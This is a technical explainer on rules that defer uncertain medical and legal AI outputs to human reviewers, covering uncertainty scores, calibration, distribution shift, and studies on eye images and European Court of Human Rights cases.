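# Deferring uncertain medical and legal AI outputs to human reviewers when the hospital or jurisdiction changes

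## What a deferral rule does and what it assumes

A deferral rule determines, for each case, whether an AI system's output stands or the case goes to a human reviewer, such as a clinician, a lawyer or a benefits officer. Engineers worked out the mathematics of such rules in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. Later researchers have written about them under the names reject option, selective classification and learning to defer.

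Besides the model, the rule needs an uncertainty score and a cut-off. The score is a number computed for each case that should be higher when the model is more likely to be wrong. Cases that score above the cut-off go to the reviewer. A single model (one trained network or language model) is enough to produce the score. Some methods train several models separately, called an ensemble, and compare their answers, but this costs more, and a hospital that bought one finished product can't do this.

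### Two cases

For example, a technician photographs a diabetic patient's retina at a routine eye check, and a model checks the image for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. The model estimates a 36 percent probability of disease, so it outputs "healthy". The simplest uncertainty score is the model's estimated probability that its output is wrong, here 36 percent. The clinic defers images that score above 30 percent, so this one goes to an ophthalmologist, who finds that the eye is healthy.

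Suppose a model reads a housing benefit claim form and the claimant's bank statements, and outputs "not eligible" with a probability of 92 percent. The score is 0.08, well under the same cut-off, so a refusal letter goes out and no officer opens the file. But the claimant did qualify, because part of the income on the statements was a disability payment, which this scheme doesn't count.

In the first case, a specialist spent time confirming a correct output. The second case was an escaped error, a wrong output that the rule did not defer, and it will be discovered only if the claimant appeals. To catch it, the agency would have needed a cut-off below 0.08, and officers might then be reading most of the files again.

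### Ten images worked by hand

The table below gives illustrative numbers for ten eye images. One model was right on seven and wrong on three. Scores A and B are alternative uncertainty scores for the same ten outputs.

| Image | Model's output | Correct answer | Output right? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | healthy | yes | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 2 | healthy | healthy | yes | 0.20 | 0.01 |
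| 3 | diseased | diseased | yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 4 | healthy | healthy | yes | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 5 | healthy | diseased | no | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 6 | healthy | healthy | yes | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 7 | diseased | healthy | no | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 8 | healthy | healthy | yes | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 9 | diseased | diseased | yes | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 10 | healthy | diseased | no | 0.40 | 0.08 |

With score A and a cut-off of 0.30, the outputs on images 1 to 5 stand, and images 6 to 10 go to the reviewer. Coverage, the share of cases on which the output stands, is 5 out of 10, or 50 percent. Selective risk, the error rate among those cases, is 1 out of 5, or 20 percent. The one error is image 5, a diseased eye that the model labelled healthy. Without the rule, the error rate would be 30 percent.

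El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) define coverage and selective risk in symbols in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Let g(x) be 1 when the output on case x stands and 0 when it does not. Coverage is the average of g, written E[g(X)]. Selective risk is E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)], where f(X) is the output, Y is the correct answer, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Multiplying coverage by selective risk gives the share of all cases in which a wrong output stands. With coverage of 0.5 and selective risk of 0.2, that share is 0.1, or one image in ten.

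A score is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that outputs given 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time. Score A is perfectly calibrated on these ten outputs, because four of the five that the model gave 80 percent were right, as were three of the five it gave 60 percent. Score B is badly calibrated, because it implies probabilities between 92 and 99 percent for outputs that were right 70 percent of the time.

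B is still the better score for deferral. With a cut-off of 0.05, the rule releases the seven right outputs and defers the three wrong ones. B has good ranking, meaning that it places wrong outputs above right ones, whatever its absolute values. Pairing each wrong output with each right one gives 21 pairs. Score B puts the wrong output higher in all 21, while score A does so in 8, ties in 10 and puts the right output higher in 3.

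A score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deferral. If a model is wrong on three images in ten, giving every image an error score of 0.30 is exactly calibrated, but no cut-off can separate the images it gets wrong from those it gets right. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, make the same point about a predictor that always returns the average.

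*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures ranking against a perfect ordering. For a model that is right on 70 percent of cases, the accuracy ceiling is 100 percent at any coverage up to 70 percent. At higher coverage, the ceiling is 0.7 divided by the coverage, which gives 87.5 percent at 80 percent coverage. Score B reaches this ceiling, while Score A falls 20 points short of it at 50 percent coverage. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot close this gap, because the rule still releases the same images at any given coverage.

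Calibration also matters, because it gives the cut-off a meaning. A clinic that took score B at face value and kept its cut-off of 0.30 would release all ten images, including the errors. The A scores add up to 3, the true number of errors, while the B scores add up to only 0.37. Multiplying every B score by eight would bring the total to 2.96, which is about right, without changing the order. But nobody could know to multiply by eight without knowing the correct answer for at least some images.

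### The missing calibration set

A calibration set supplies those answers. It consists of labelled cases (those whose correct answer someone has established) that the developer keeps out of training and uses only to adjust probabilities or set the cut-off. Training cases are unsuitable because the model has already been fitted to them. Lachenbruch and Mickey measured this effect for simple statistical classifiers in a 1968 paper, reprinted in the anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). In 288 simulated samples, error estimates that reused the training cases missed the true error rate by more than 20 percentage points 88 times. Leaving out one case at a time and testing on it reduced such misses to 42.

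Often there is no such set. Labels can take years to arrive. In one task that Fisch and colleagues study, the model estimates whether a patient will develop lung cancer within six years of a scan, so a "no" takes six years to confirm. Labels may also be missing for the outputs released without human review, which are the ones whose error rate is in question. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a system like this, in which human feedback comes late and only on cases that went to a person.

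Privacy law may forbid a hospital to send its labelled images to the vendor who could use them. A small site may have too few labelled images to estimate the error rate precisely. If a clinic checks 50 released images and finds no error, the true error rate could still be nearly 6 percent (at 95 percent confidence). A vendor may also sell a closed model and not share its own held-out cases. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) notes that regulation may prevent a hospital from adapting a model much to local conditions, so even a site with labels may have little freedom to use them.

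### Noise, ignorance and shift

Models make mistakes on two kinds of cases. In noisy cases, the input does not determine the answer. A blurred photograph may fit a healthy eye and a mildly diseased one equally well, and two judges may disagree about whether a tenant gave "reasonable" notice. In other cases, the model's training data contained nothing similar. A benefits model trained only on salaried employees may have no sound basis for assessing a courier who works through three apps.

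*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls deferral due to noise "ambiguity rejection" and deferral due to ignorance "novelty rejection". It also counts the errors of a model too simple for its task as ambiguity. More training data of the right kind can remove ignorance but not noise. The distinction also affects how much a reviewer can help. A benefits officer may find the courier's claim easy, while an ophthalmologist with only the same blurred photograph may do no better than the model and will probably want a new photograph.

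A model is more likely to be given cases its training did not cover when it is used in a new hospital or jurisdiction. Distribution shift is any difference between the cases used to build a model and the cases it is later used on, and it takes several forms.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the correct answer for a given input stays the same. It can happen when a hospital buys a new retinal camera that takes darker pictures, or when a benefits office takes over a rural district where the same statute applies but most applicants have seasonal work.

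Prevalence shift is a change in how common each correct answer is. It happens when an eye model moves from a screening clinic, where one patient in ten has retinopathy, to a specialist hospital, where half do, or when a factory closes and the share of valid unemployment claims jumps. Suppose an image has a 20 percent chance of showing disease at the screening clinic, which is odds of 1 to 4. The starting odds of disease are nine times higher at the specialist hospital, so the odds for the same image become 9 to 4, or 69 percent. The model still puts the chance of disease at 0.20 and answers "healthy", which is now probably wrong.

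Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. If a screening programme decides to count only moderate or worse retinopathy as disease, the correct label for an image with mild damage changes from "diseased" to "healthy". If a legislature raises an income limit, a claim that was rightly refused in June can be valid in July. The claim form is the same in both months, so its uncertainty score is too. This is one reason why a change in the inputs is, as Fisch and colleagues put it, neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. Accuracy can fall after a legislature amends a statute even though the claims look the same, and it may not fall when a new camera changes the images.

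### From the reject option to learning to defer

The engineer C. K. Chow derived an optimum rejection rule in 1957 and returned to it in 1970; *Machine Recognition of Patterns* reprints both papers. A machine that reads characters could withhold its decision on a doubtful pattern and leave it for a rescan or manual inspection. Chow's rule rejects a pattern when the largest of the class probabilities, given that pattern, is below 1 − t. The threshold t depends on how harmful an error is compared with a rejection. No other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer patterns, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) still gives it as the optimum. Chow also noted that the rule rejects some patterns the machine would have read correctly, and that each further cut in errors requires more rejections than the last.

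The 1970 paper contains a result that bears directly on missing labels. Let R(s) be the share of patterns rejected at threshold s. Then the error rate at threshold t is

E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s),

so a designer can calculate the error rate from the rejections alone, without identifying a single error. (Chow's error rate counts errors among all patterns, so it is the share of escaped errors and not the selective risk.) Score A in the table confirms it. As the threshold passes 0.20, the share of rejected images drops from 1 to 0.5, which contributes 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, and one image in ten is indeed an escaped error. With score B the same calculation gives 0.037 once all ten images go through, against a true error rate of 0.30. The formula needs the true probabilities, and Chow conceded that in most tasks designers do not fully know them.

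El-Yaniv and Wiener asked how much coverage a rule can keep at a given risk. They assumed noise-free data and a training algorithm that picks from a fixed set of candidate classifiers. A rule that rejects every case on which the candidates that fit the training data disagree makes no errors on the cases it accepts. If the set of candidates is finite, the share of cases the rule rejects shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training cases. They also proved that for linear classifiers, of which there are infinitely many, an unfavourable distribution can force the rule to reject everything. Medical and legal data are not noise-free, so these guarantees do not carry over to them, although the terms "risk" and "coverage" do.

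The rules described so far depend only on the model, but Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected in *Predict Responsibly* that the reviewer makes mistakes too. In their hypothetical example, a model is poor at detecting melanoma without pigment and a doctor is even worse at it. Deferring these cases because the model is uncertain makes the combined result worse. They proposed learning to defer, which accounts for the reviewer's errors during training, and proved that the older approach is the special case where the reviewer's loss is the same on every case.

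*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train the classifier together with the rejector, which decides when to defer. If errors by the model and the reviewer count equally, the best rule defers exactly when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model. So if the model has a 70 percent chance of being right and the reviewer 60 percent, the output should stand, even though a rule that defers whenever the model's chance of error exceeds 20 percent would send it to the reviewer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) reviews later work on several experts, missing expert labels and conditions that change over time.

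The standard form of the method requires both the correct answer and the expert's decision for each training case. A site with no labelled cases to spare must use a score and a cut-off instead, and assume that its reviewers do better than the model on the cases they receive.

### Diabetic retinopathy, 2017

*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) was an early clinical demonstration of the score-and-cut-off approach. The team used clinician-graded retinal photographs from a public competition, 35,126 for training and 53,576 for testing. To score uncertainty, they ran each image through the same network repeatedly, switching off a random part each time, and measured how much the answers varied. They then set aside the most uncertain test images, as if referring them to a doctor, and measured accuracy on the rest.

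For detecting mild or worse disease, referring the most uncertain 20 percent of images left an accuracy of at least 90 percent on the rest, compared with about 87 percent when a random 20 percent were referred. Errors therefore fell modestly, from about 13 to about 10 per 100 released images. This implies that the network was wrong on roughly a quarter of the images it referred and right on the others. A perfect ranking would have placed all 13 errors in every 100 images among the 20 referred.

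The choice of score also mattered. When Leibig and colleagues used the network's ordinary output probability, referral on the mild-disease task did worse than random referral until about 30 percent of cases were referred. With the repeated-run score, the gain carried over to Messidor, a separate set of 1,200 images not used in training. Referring 20 percent of those images raised the AUC from 0.936 to 0.956. AUC measures how well the network separates diseased from healthy eyes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

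The score flagged ambiguous images better than unfamiliar ones. At one cut-off, nearly 20 percent of the referred images came from patients whose other eye had the opposite label, compared with about 8 percent of the images the network kept. But the score did not cleanly separate the competition's eye images from 49,101 everyday photographs with no retina in them. A second network, built to recognise familiar inputs, separated them much better. No doctor reviewed the referred images, so the experiment did not measure the combined accuracy of network and doctor.

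Messidor may also have been an easy test, since the networks performed better on its images than on those from the competition. A follow-up, *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), tested harder changes. Referral still helped when the new images showed more severe disease than the training images. But when the new images came from another country, most methods failed, and performance on the images that were not referred fell as the share of referrals rose.

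## Getting an uncertainty score from one classifier

The 2017 retinopathy study showed that the choice of score matters even when the classifier is already trained. A site can compute all the scores below without labelled cases, but several have settings that developers normally tune on such cases. A site without a calibration set has to accept those settings without checking them.

### Class probabilities

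The last layer of a classifier produces one number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If answer k has logit vₖ, its probability is exp(vₖ) / Σ exp(vⱼ). Suppose a network that checks eye photographs for glaucoma produces logits of 2.0 for "healthy" and 0.5 for "glaucoma". The probability of "healthy" is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 82 percent. The uncertainty score from the earlier eye and benefits examples is one minus the highest probability, which is 0.18 here.

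Chow's rule also uses this score. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) describes the score as a popular default that has performed reliably compared with the alternatives.

Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, uses all the probabilities, not just the highest. With two possible answers, it ranks cases in the same order as the highest probability does, but with three it may not. Suppose a classifier of tenancy disputes gives one case probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0 for "succeeds", "partly succeeds" and "fails", and another case 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Entropy is higher for the second case (0.95 against 0.69), so a rule based on entropy defers that case before the other. But if the probabilities are right, the classifier is wrong more often on cases like the first (45 percent of the time against 40), so the highest probability is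 the better guide for catching errors here.

Both scores can fail to flag a case that is unlike the training data. An unfamiliar image may lie far from the boundary the classifier learned between the answers, and softmax then gives one answer a probability close to 1.

### Running the network several times

The repeated runs in the 2017 study use Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout randomly switches off units during training, and Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training. N runs therefore give N slightly different sets of probabilities, which a site can turn into a score in three ways. It can average each class's probability across the runs and subtract the highest average from one, take the variance of the probabilities across the runs, or use BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which is the entropy of the average probabilities minus the average entropy of the separate runs.

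Suppose four runs give one image glaucoma probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another image 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Both average 0.5, so the first score is the same for both images. Variance and BALD are both 0 for the first image, while the second has a variance of 0.16 and a BALD of 0.37. These two scores measure disagreement between runs, which should indicate ignorance. But they give the first image the lowest possible score, even though the network will be wrong on half of such images if its probabilities are right.

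SWAG (stochastic weight averaging with a fitted Gaussian) varies the weights and leaves all the units on. Late in training, the weights move around a good solution. SWAG records them at intervals, averages them and fits a Gaussian distribution to their scatter. The site then draws N sets of weights from the Gaussian and runs each case through all of them. All the draws lie near one solution, so an error they all share produces no spread in their outputs. A Bayesian neural network instead learns a mean and a spread for every weight during training.

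The Laplace approximation measures how steeply a trained network's training loss rises as the weights move away from their final values. The steeper the rise, the more closely the data determine the weights, because fewer other values would have fitted about as well. The result is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, whose covariance is the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. That matrix is too large to handle for a whole network, so engineers often apply the method only to the last layer.

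For two possible answers, let m be the average gap between the logits and v its variance. The probability is then roughly σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A gap of 2 with no variance gives 88 percent. With a variance of 8, the same gap gives 73 percent, though the predicted answer doesn't change. A last-layer version doesn't capture uncertainty that arises earlier in the network, so two quite different images that produce the same features get the same score.

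The usual comparator for all these methods is an ensemble, whose networks start training from different random weights.

### Distance to the training data

Other scores measure how far a case lies from the training cases in feature space, where each case is represented by the numbers the network computes just before its last layer. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) limits how much each layer can stretch distances and replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, whose variance grows with distance from the training data. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) fits one Gaussian per class to the features of the training cases. It treats a case as unfamiliar if its density is low under all of these Gaussians, and uses the entropy of the class probabilities as a separate score for ambiguity.

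Distance from the training data is a poor guide to ordinary errors. Suppose that a measurement of the eye averages −2 in healthy eyes and 2 in diseased ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and that the groups are equally common. An eye measuring 0 is equally likely to be healthy or diseased, and an eye measuring 4 is almost certainly diseased. But the density of training cases is 0.054 at 0 and only 0.027 at 4, so a density score defers the eye measuring 4 first, although it is easier to classify.

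Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this argument in general form in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* and test it on everyday photographs. When they based the uncertainty score on one network's highest class probability, a wrong output scored as more uncertain than a right one in 90 percent of pairs. The figure fell to 85 percent with energy and 79 percent with ODIN, two scores designed to spot unfamiliar inputs. They did not test SNGP or DDU, but a score based on feature density has the same problem.

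Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, add that distance from the training data can be a misleading measure of uncertainty, even for unfamiliar cases. In a benefits version of their example, a model trained only on claims with incomes near the legal limit can learn where the limit is and will handle very low and very high incomes well, however far they are from the training data. A model trained only on claims with very low and very high incomes has to guess where the limit is and may misjudge claims near it.

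Slavutsky and Blei simulated the second situation by removing the middle of the range from the training data. Two distance-based methods, DUE and DUL, gave their highest uncertainty at the edges, where the model had plenty of data. SNGP correctly gave higher uncertainty in the middle but predicted poorly. Their method, VIDS, did best, though their tests on real data compared accuracy and did not involve deferral.

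### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. If the network classifies images as glaucoma or not, the parameters are two positive numbers, and both (2, 2) and (50, 50) imply a 50 percent chance of glaucoma. A common uncertainty score divides the number of classes by the sum of the parameters, which gives 0.5 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second. The higher score is meant to indicate an unfamiliar image, and the lower score a familiar kind of image that is ambiguous. If this worked, a single run of the network would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

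A typical training loss is E‖π − y‖² + λ·KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1)), where π is a set of probabilities drawn from the network's Dirichlet distribution, Dir(α), and y is the correct answer. The first term rewards assigning high probability to the correct answer. The second term pulls the parameters α towards (1, 1), which represents no evidence, and λ sets how strongly.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that when such losses use a logarithmic first term, the ideal parameter for each class is 1 + ηₖ/λ, where ηₖ is the true probability of that class. For two classes and λ = 0.01, the parameters always add up to 102, and the uncertainty score is 2/102, or about 0.02. Uncertainty from limited training data should vanish as the data grow without limit, but this score stays at a value set by the developer's choice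 of λ. An ideally trained network would therefore give every familiar case the same score, so the score could not show which of those cases are more likely to be errors. Shen and colleagues conclude that these networks work mainly as detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) compares evidential uncertainty with a reference distribution and also finds that the values have no quantitative meaning. It defends the method because many tasks need only relative values. Deferral is one of those tasks. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to search-engine clicks, accepts the criticism and uses the method as a heuristic.

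Tuning is the harder problem for a site without labelled cases. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that accuracy depends heavily on the strength of a penalty for wrong evidence, and nobody can check whether the chosen strength is a good one without labelled cases. The paper also shows that training can stall on cases for which the network outputs no evidence.

The methods also differ in what they require and in how often the network has to run.

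| Score | Needed besides an ordinary trained network | Runs per case |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, entropy | nothing | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | dropout layers and the means to switch them on | N, often 10 |
| SWAG | weights saved late in training | N |
| Laplace, last layer | the weights and the training data | 1 |
| SNGP | a network built and trained for it | 1 |
| DDU | a network trained for it, and the training cases' features | 1 |
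| Evidential | a network trained with a special loss | 1 |
| Ensemble | further networks, trained separately | N |

A hospital whose vendor supplies only class probabilities is confined to the first row.

### Changing the training loss

A developer who controls training can try to improve the class probabilities themselves. The standard loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, followed a network through training to see why this loss makes it overconfident. Once the network classifies its training cases correctly, training can still lower the loss by enlarging the weights, which pushes all the probabilities towards 0 or 1. The network then also becomes steadily more confident in its wrong answers on new cases.

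Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. With γ = 2, the loss shrinks to a hundredth at p = 0.9 but only to about half at p = 0.3. Training therefore gains little from raising the probability of a correct answer from 90 to 99 percent. Mukhoti and colleagues show that this amounts to rewarding higher entropy, with γ setting the size of the reward. *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023) reports that focal loss can overcorrect and produce underconfidence, and proposes a variant that also widens the gap between the correct answer and its rivals.

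Label smoothing changes the training target for the correct class from 1 to 1 − α + α/K and for each other class from 0 to α/K, where K is the number of classes and α sets the amount of smoothing. With two classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 95 and 5 percent.

Both methods improve calibration, but better calibration doesn't guarantee that errors get lower confidence than correct answers. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on 100 classes of everyday images, focal loss cut one network's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 15.0 to 5.7 percentage points. On an easier set of ten classes, the selective risk averaged over all coverages was 0.95 percent with cross-entropy, 0.99 percent with focal loss and 2.59 percent with label smoothing. All three networks had nearly the same accuracy, so label smoothing had made the ranking much worse.

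Xia and colleagues explain how label smoothing damages the ranking of outputs by confidence. Compared with cross-entropy, it pushes the winning logit down by an amount proportional to α(q − 1/K), where q is the true probability that the output is right, α is the amount of smoothing and K is the number of classes. Confidence therefore falls most for the outputs most likely to be right. With two classes and α = 0.1, the expression equals 0.049 for an output that is right 99 percent of the time and 0.010 for one that is right 60 percent of the time. A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would still rank the outputs in the same order, but no network fits all its cases equally well.

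In one study, label-smoothed networks for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, had to withhold almost every output to reach a selective risk (the error rate on the outputs they kept) of 1 percent. Rescaling each case's logits by their overall size after training largely repaired the ranking of cases by confidence. Published training recipes often include label smoothing by default, so anyone who takes over a finished network should ask whether it was used.

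The confident-error regulariser directly trains how the classifier ranks cases by confidence. It compares the cases in each training batch in pairs. If the case with the larger error also has the higher confidence, it adds the squared difference in confidence to the loss. For example, a wrong output at 0.9 paired with a correct one at 0.7 adds 0.04, but the pair would add nothing if the confidences were swapped. The method needs mistakes to learn from, and a network that fits its training cases almost perfectly makes few on them. Choosing the weight of the penalty again requires labelled cases.

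### Glaucoma, 2025

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared several of these scores on the same task. They used 101,442 fundus images (photographs of the back of the eye) from a glaucoma screening competition, with 70 percent for training, 20 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. About 3 percent of the images showed glaucoma. Every method used the same type of 50-layer network.

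Five methods supplied uncertainty scores: class probabilities, a ten-network ensemble, SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian neural network. For all but class probabilities, the score was the variance of the glaucoma probability over ten runs.

Two learned-deferral methods added "defer" as a third possible answer. The one-stage method used the loss −α log p_y − (1 − α) log(p_y + p_defer), where p_y is the probability of the correct answer. Putting probability on deferral lowers the second term but not the first. The two-stage method trained a small network on an ensemble's outputs with the loss −log p_y − β log p_defer. To change the share of deferred cases, a developer has to retrain with a different α or β, so Wundram and Baumgartner trained ten models of each kind.

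Neither loss includes a reviewer's decisions, so the comparison does not test the main advantage of learning to defer, allowing for the reviewer's mistakes.

A network that labeled all of these images "healthy" would be right 97 percent of the time. Wundram and Baumgartner therefore measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on healthy eyes and the accuracy on eyes with glaucoma. Before any deferral, the Bayesian network detected only 39 percent of glaucoma cases, the ensemble 49 percent, the dropout network 65 percent and SWAG 71 percent.

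With class probabilities, SWAG and the Bayesian network, balanced accuracy on the remaining images rose as more were deferred, as it should. With dropout, it fell steadily because the dropout-based rule was deferring images that the network classified correctly and keeping its mistakes.

Both learned-deferral methods did well at first but got worse as they deferred more cases, one from about 15 percent deferral and the other from about 40 percent. The two-stage method had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Small changes in α or β also greatly changed the share of cases deferred.

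The uncertainty methods produced scores that bunched near zero, so a small change in the cut-off could take the rule from deferring some images to deferring all of them. With the Bayesian network, the useful cut-offs differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. The variance of probabilities is naturally small. For example, ten runs that all give probabilities between 0.97 and 0.99 have a variance of at most 0.0001. A clinic can avoid the jumps by ranking images by score and deferring a fixed share, as long as few scores are exactly equal.

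To simulate shift, Wundram and Baumgartner added five levels of artificial noise and five of blur to the test images. Blur made little difference. Under noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network kept improving as the deferral rate rose. The two-stage method got worse at every level of deferral, and with the one-stage method, a lower deferral cost sometimes led to fewer deferrals. SWAG did best overall, and dropout was the worst of the uncertainty methods.

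Every model performed poorly on Chákṣu, a set of fundus images from a camera not represented in the competition data. AUC ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. The ensemble detected 4 percent of glaucoma cases, and the two-stage method detected none. SWAG detected 71 percent but labelled 79 percent of healthy eyes as diseased.

Wundram and Baumgartner considered deferral results meaningless at this level and did not pursue them. It is therefore unclear whether the scores rose on the new images, which matters to a clinic. If they rose, a fixed cut-off would have sent most of the images to a doctor, and the rule would have failed safely. If they stayed near zero, nearly all the errors would have gone unreviewed.

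### European Court of Human Rights, 2024

*The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) ran the corresponding comparison in law. It used about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with the oldest 9,000 for training and the newest 1,000 for testing. In two tasks, a model used a description of the facts to identify which of 14 articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant had invoked, or which the court had found violated. In a third, it received the invoked articles and had to identify the violated ones. The descriptions come from the judgments, which the court often finalises only once the outcome is known, so the models were classifying past decisions rather than forecasting new ones.

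The team combined five BERT-type language models with four training losses and four scores, giving 80 configurations per task. The scores were the highest class probability and the three dropout scores, each from ten runs. The team evaluated each configuration by the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, where lower is better.

All three dropout scores beat the plain class probability for every model, loss and task. On the violation task with the ordinary loss, the published areas average 18.6 across the five models for class probabilities and 12.2 for BALD, where lower is better. The area also depends on the model's accuracy, so Santosh and colleagues reported a measure of ranking alone, on which 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. For the general-purpose BERT model on the same task, this measure improved from 0.149 to 0.102. The three dropout scores differed little.

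Santosh and colleagues also conclude that larger models are overconfident, but their evidence comes from a single pair, the base and large versions of LexLM, a model trained on legal texts from several jurisdictions. With class probabilities and the ordinary loss, the large version had a worse area than the base version on both violation tasks (22.8 against 20.0, and 22.6 against 16.3) but a better one on identifying the invoked articles. With BALD, which uses repeated runs, the large version was level with the base version on one violation task and better on the other. So the overconfidence was mostly in the raw class probabilities, and repeated runs removed much of it.

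They recommend the confident-error regulariser, but its benefit was small and uneven. Averaged over all models and scores, it improved the area from 13.4 to 13.0 on the violation task but worsened it slightly, from 17.8 to 18.0, on the invoked-articles task. For the large model, each batch held only two cases, so the penalty was computed from a single pair. Adding calibration error to the loss usually worsened results. The fourth loss, Gambler's loss, trains an explicit option to abstain, much as learned deferral does. It kept accuracy about the same but ranked errors less well, which agrees with the glaucoma study.

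These models are small and old by current standards. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 200 cases from the same court, half of them with a violation. The two models' stated probabilities separated violations from non-violations with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.85, while a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.84. Saka's rule for releasing outputs depends on a calibration set of several hundred cases. Saka did not test dropout, so whether its advantage carries over to much larger models is still open. Users who reach such models only through a vendor's interface cannot switch dropout on.

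### Why dropout worked in one study and not in the other

The number of runs doesn't explain the different results, since both studies used ten. Nor does the choice of variance as the score, which failed on glaucoma but did about as well as the other dropout scores on the court cases. Eye photographs aren't the obstacle either, because repeated runs with dropout worked on them for Leibig and colleagues in 2017.

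The position of dropout in the network is a more plausible cause. Wundram and Baumgartner applied it only just before the last layer, switching off 20 percent of the features there. The earlier layers produced the same output in all ten runs, so the variance could not reflect uncertainty about how the network had turned the photograph into features. Santosh and colleagues don't report where they applied dropout, but BERT-type models normally have it in every layer.

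A toy calculation shows how dropout at the end of a network can reverse the ranking. Suppose four features each add 1 to the logit gap for one image, giving a gap of 4 and a predicted probability of 98 percent. For a second image, one feature adds 0.1 and another subtracts 0.1, so the predicted probability is 50 percent. Switching off each feature 20 percent of the time, and scaling up the rest to compensate, gives a variance in the predicted probability of 0.0019 for the first image and 0.0003 for the second. The second variance is smaller because switching off weak features barely changes the output, so the rule would defer the near-certain output first. Real networks of this type have about 2,000 features at that point, and nobody has shown that this happened in the glaucoma study.

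The rarity of glaucoma may also have contributed. The test set held only about 300 images with the disease, and accuracy on them makes up half of balanced accuracy. The dropout network classified roughly 195 of them correctly, or 65 percent. Deferring 50 of those 195 would lower its accuracy on the remaining glaucoma images to 58 percent, even if the rule handled the 9,800 healthy eyes well. Santosh and colleagues averaged over 14 articles and all cut-offs, so their result depends less on a few hundred cases.

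Neither study varied the position of dropout while holding everything else fixed. A developer with a few hundred labelled cases could do this in an afternoon. A site without labelled cases cannot check whether dropout will make its uncertainty score better or worse. That is a good reason to start with the highest class probability, which has no settings to get wrong.

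## Getting an uncertainty score from one language model

A classifier computes one probability for each possible answer. A language model computes one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and builds its answer token by token. Engineers can get an uncertainty score in four ways. They can read the probabilities of the answer tokens, prompt the model for a confidence estimate, ask the same question several times and compare the answers, or use a model trained to return a probability for each option in one pass.

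One medical question, with invented numbers, illustrates all four. A 72-year-old woman has a bladder infection and no allergies. Should she take (A) nitrofurantoin, (B) trimethoprim, (C) ciprofloxacin or (D) amoxicillin? The model answers A.

### Probabilities of the answer tokens

Before the model writes its answer letter, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose A gets 0.72, B 0.14, C 0.03 and D 0.01. The remaining 0.10 goes to tokens such as "The", which would start a sentence instead. Dividing each letter's probability by their sum, 0.90, gives A a probability of 0.80, so the uncertainty score is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

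Using token probabilities as the score takes one run, but the vendor has to supply them. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, could not get usable probabilities from DeepSeek's models or from OpenAI's o3. They also point out that when a model reasons in writing first and concludes that the answer should be A, the token A is almost certain to come next, however weak the reasoning was. The score then mostly measures whether the model copies its own conclusion.

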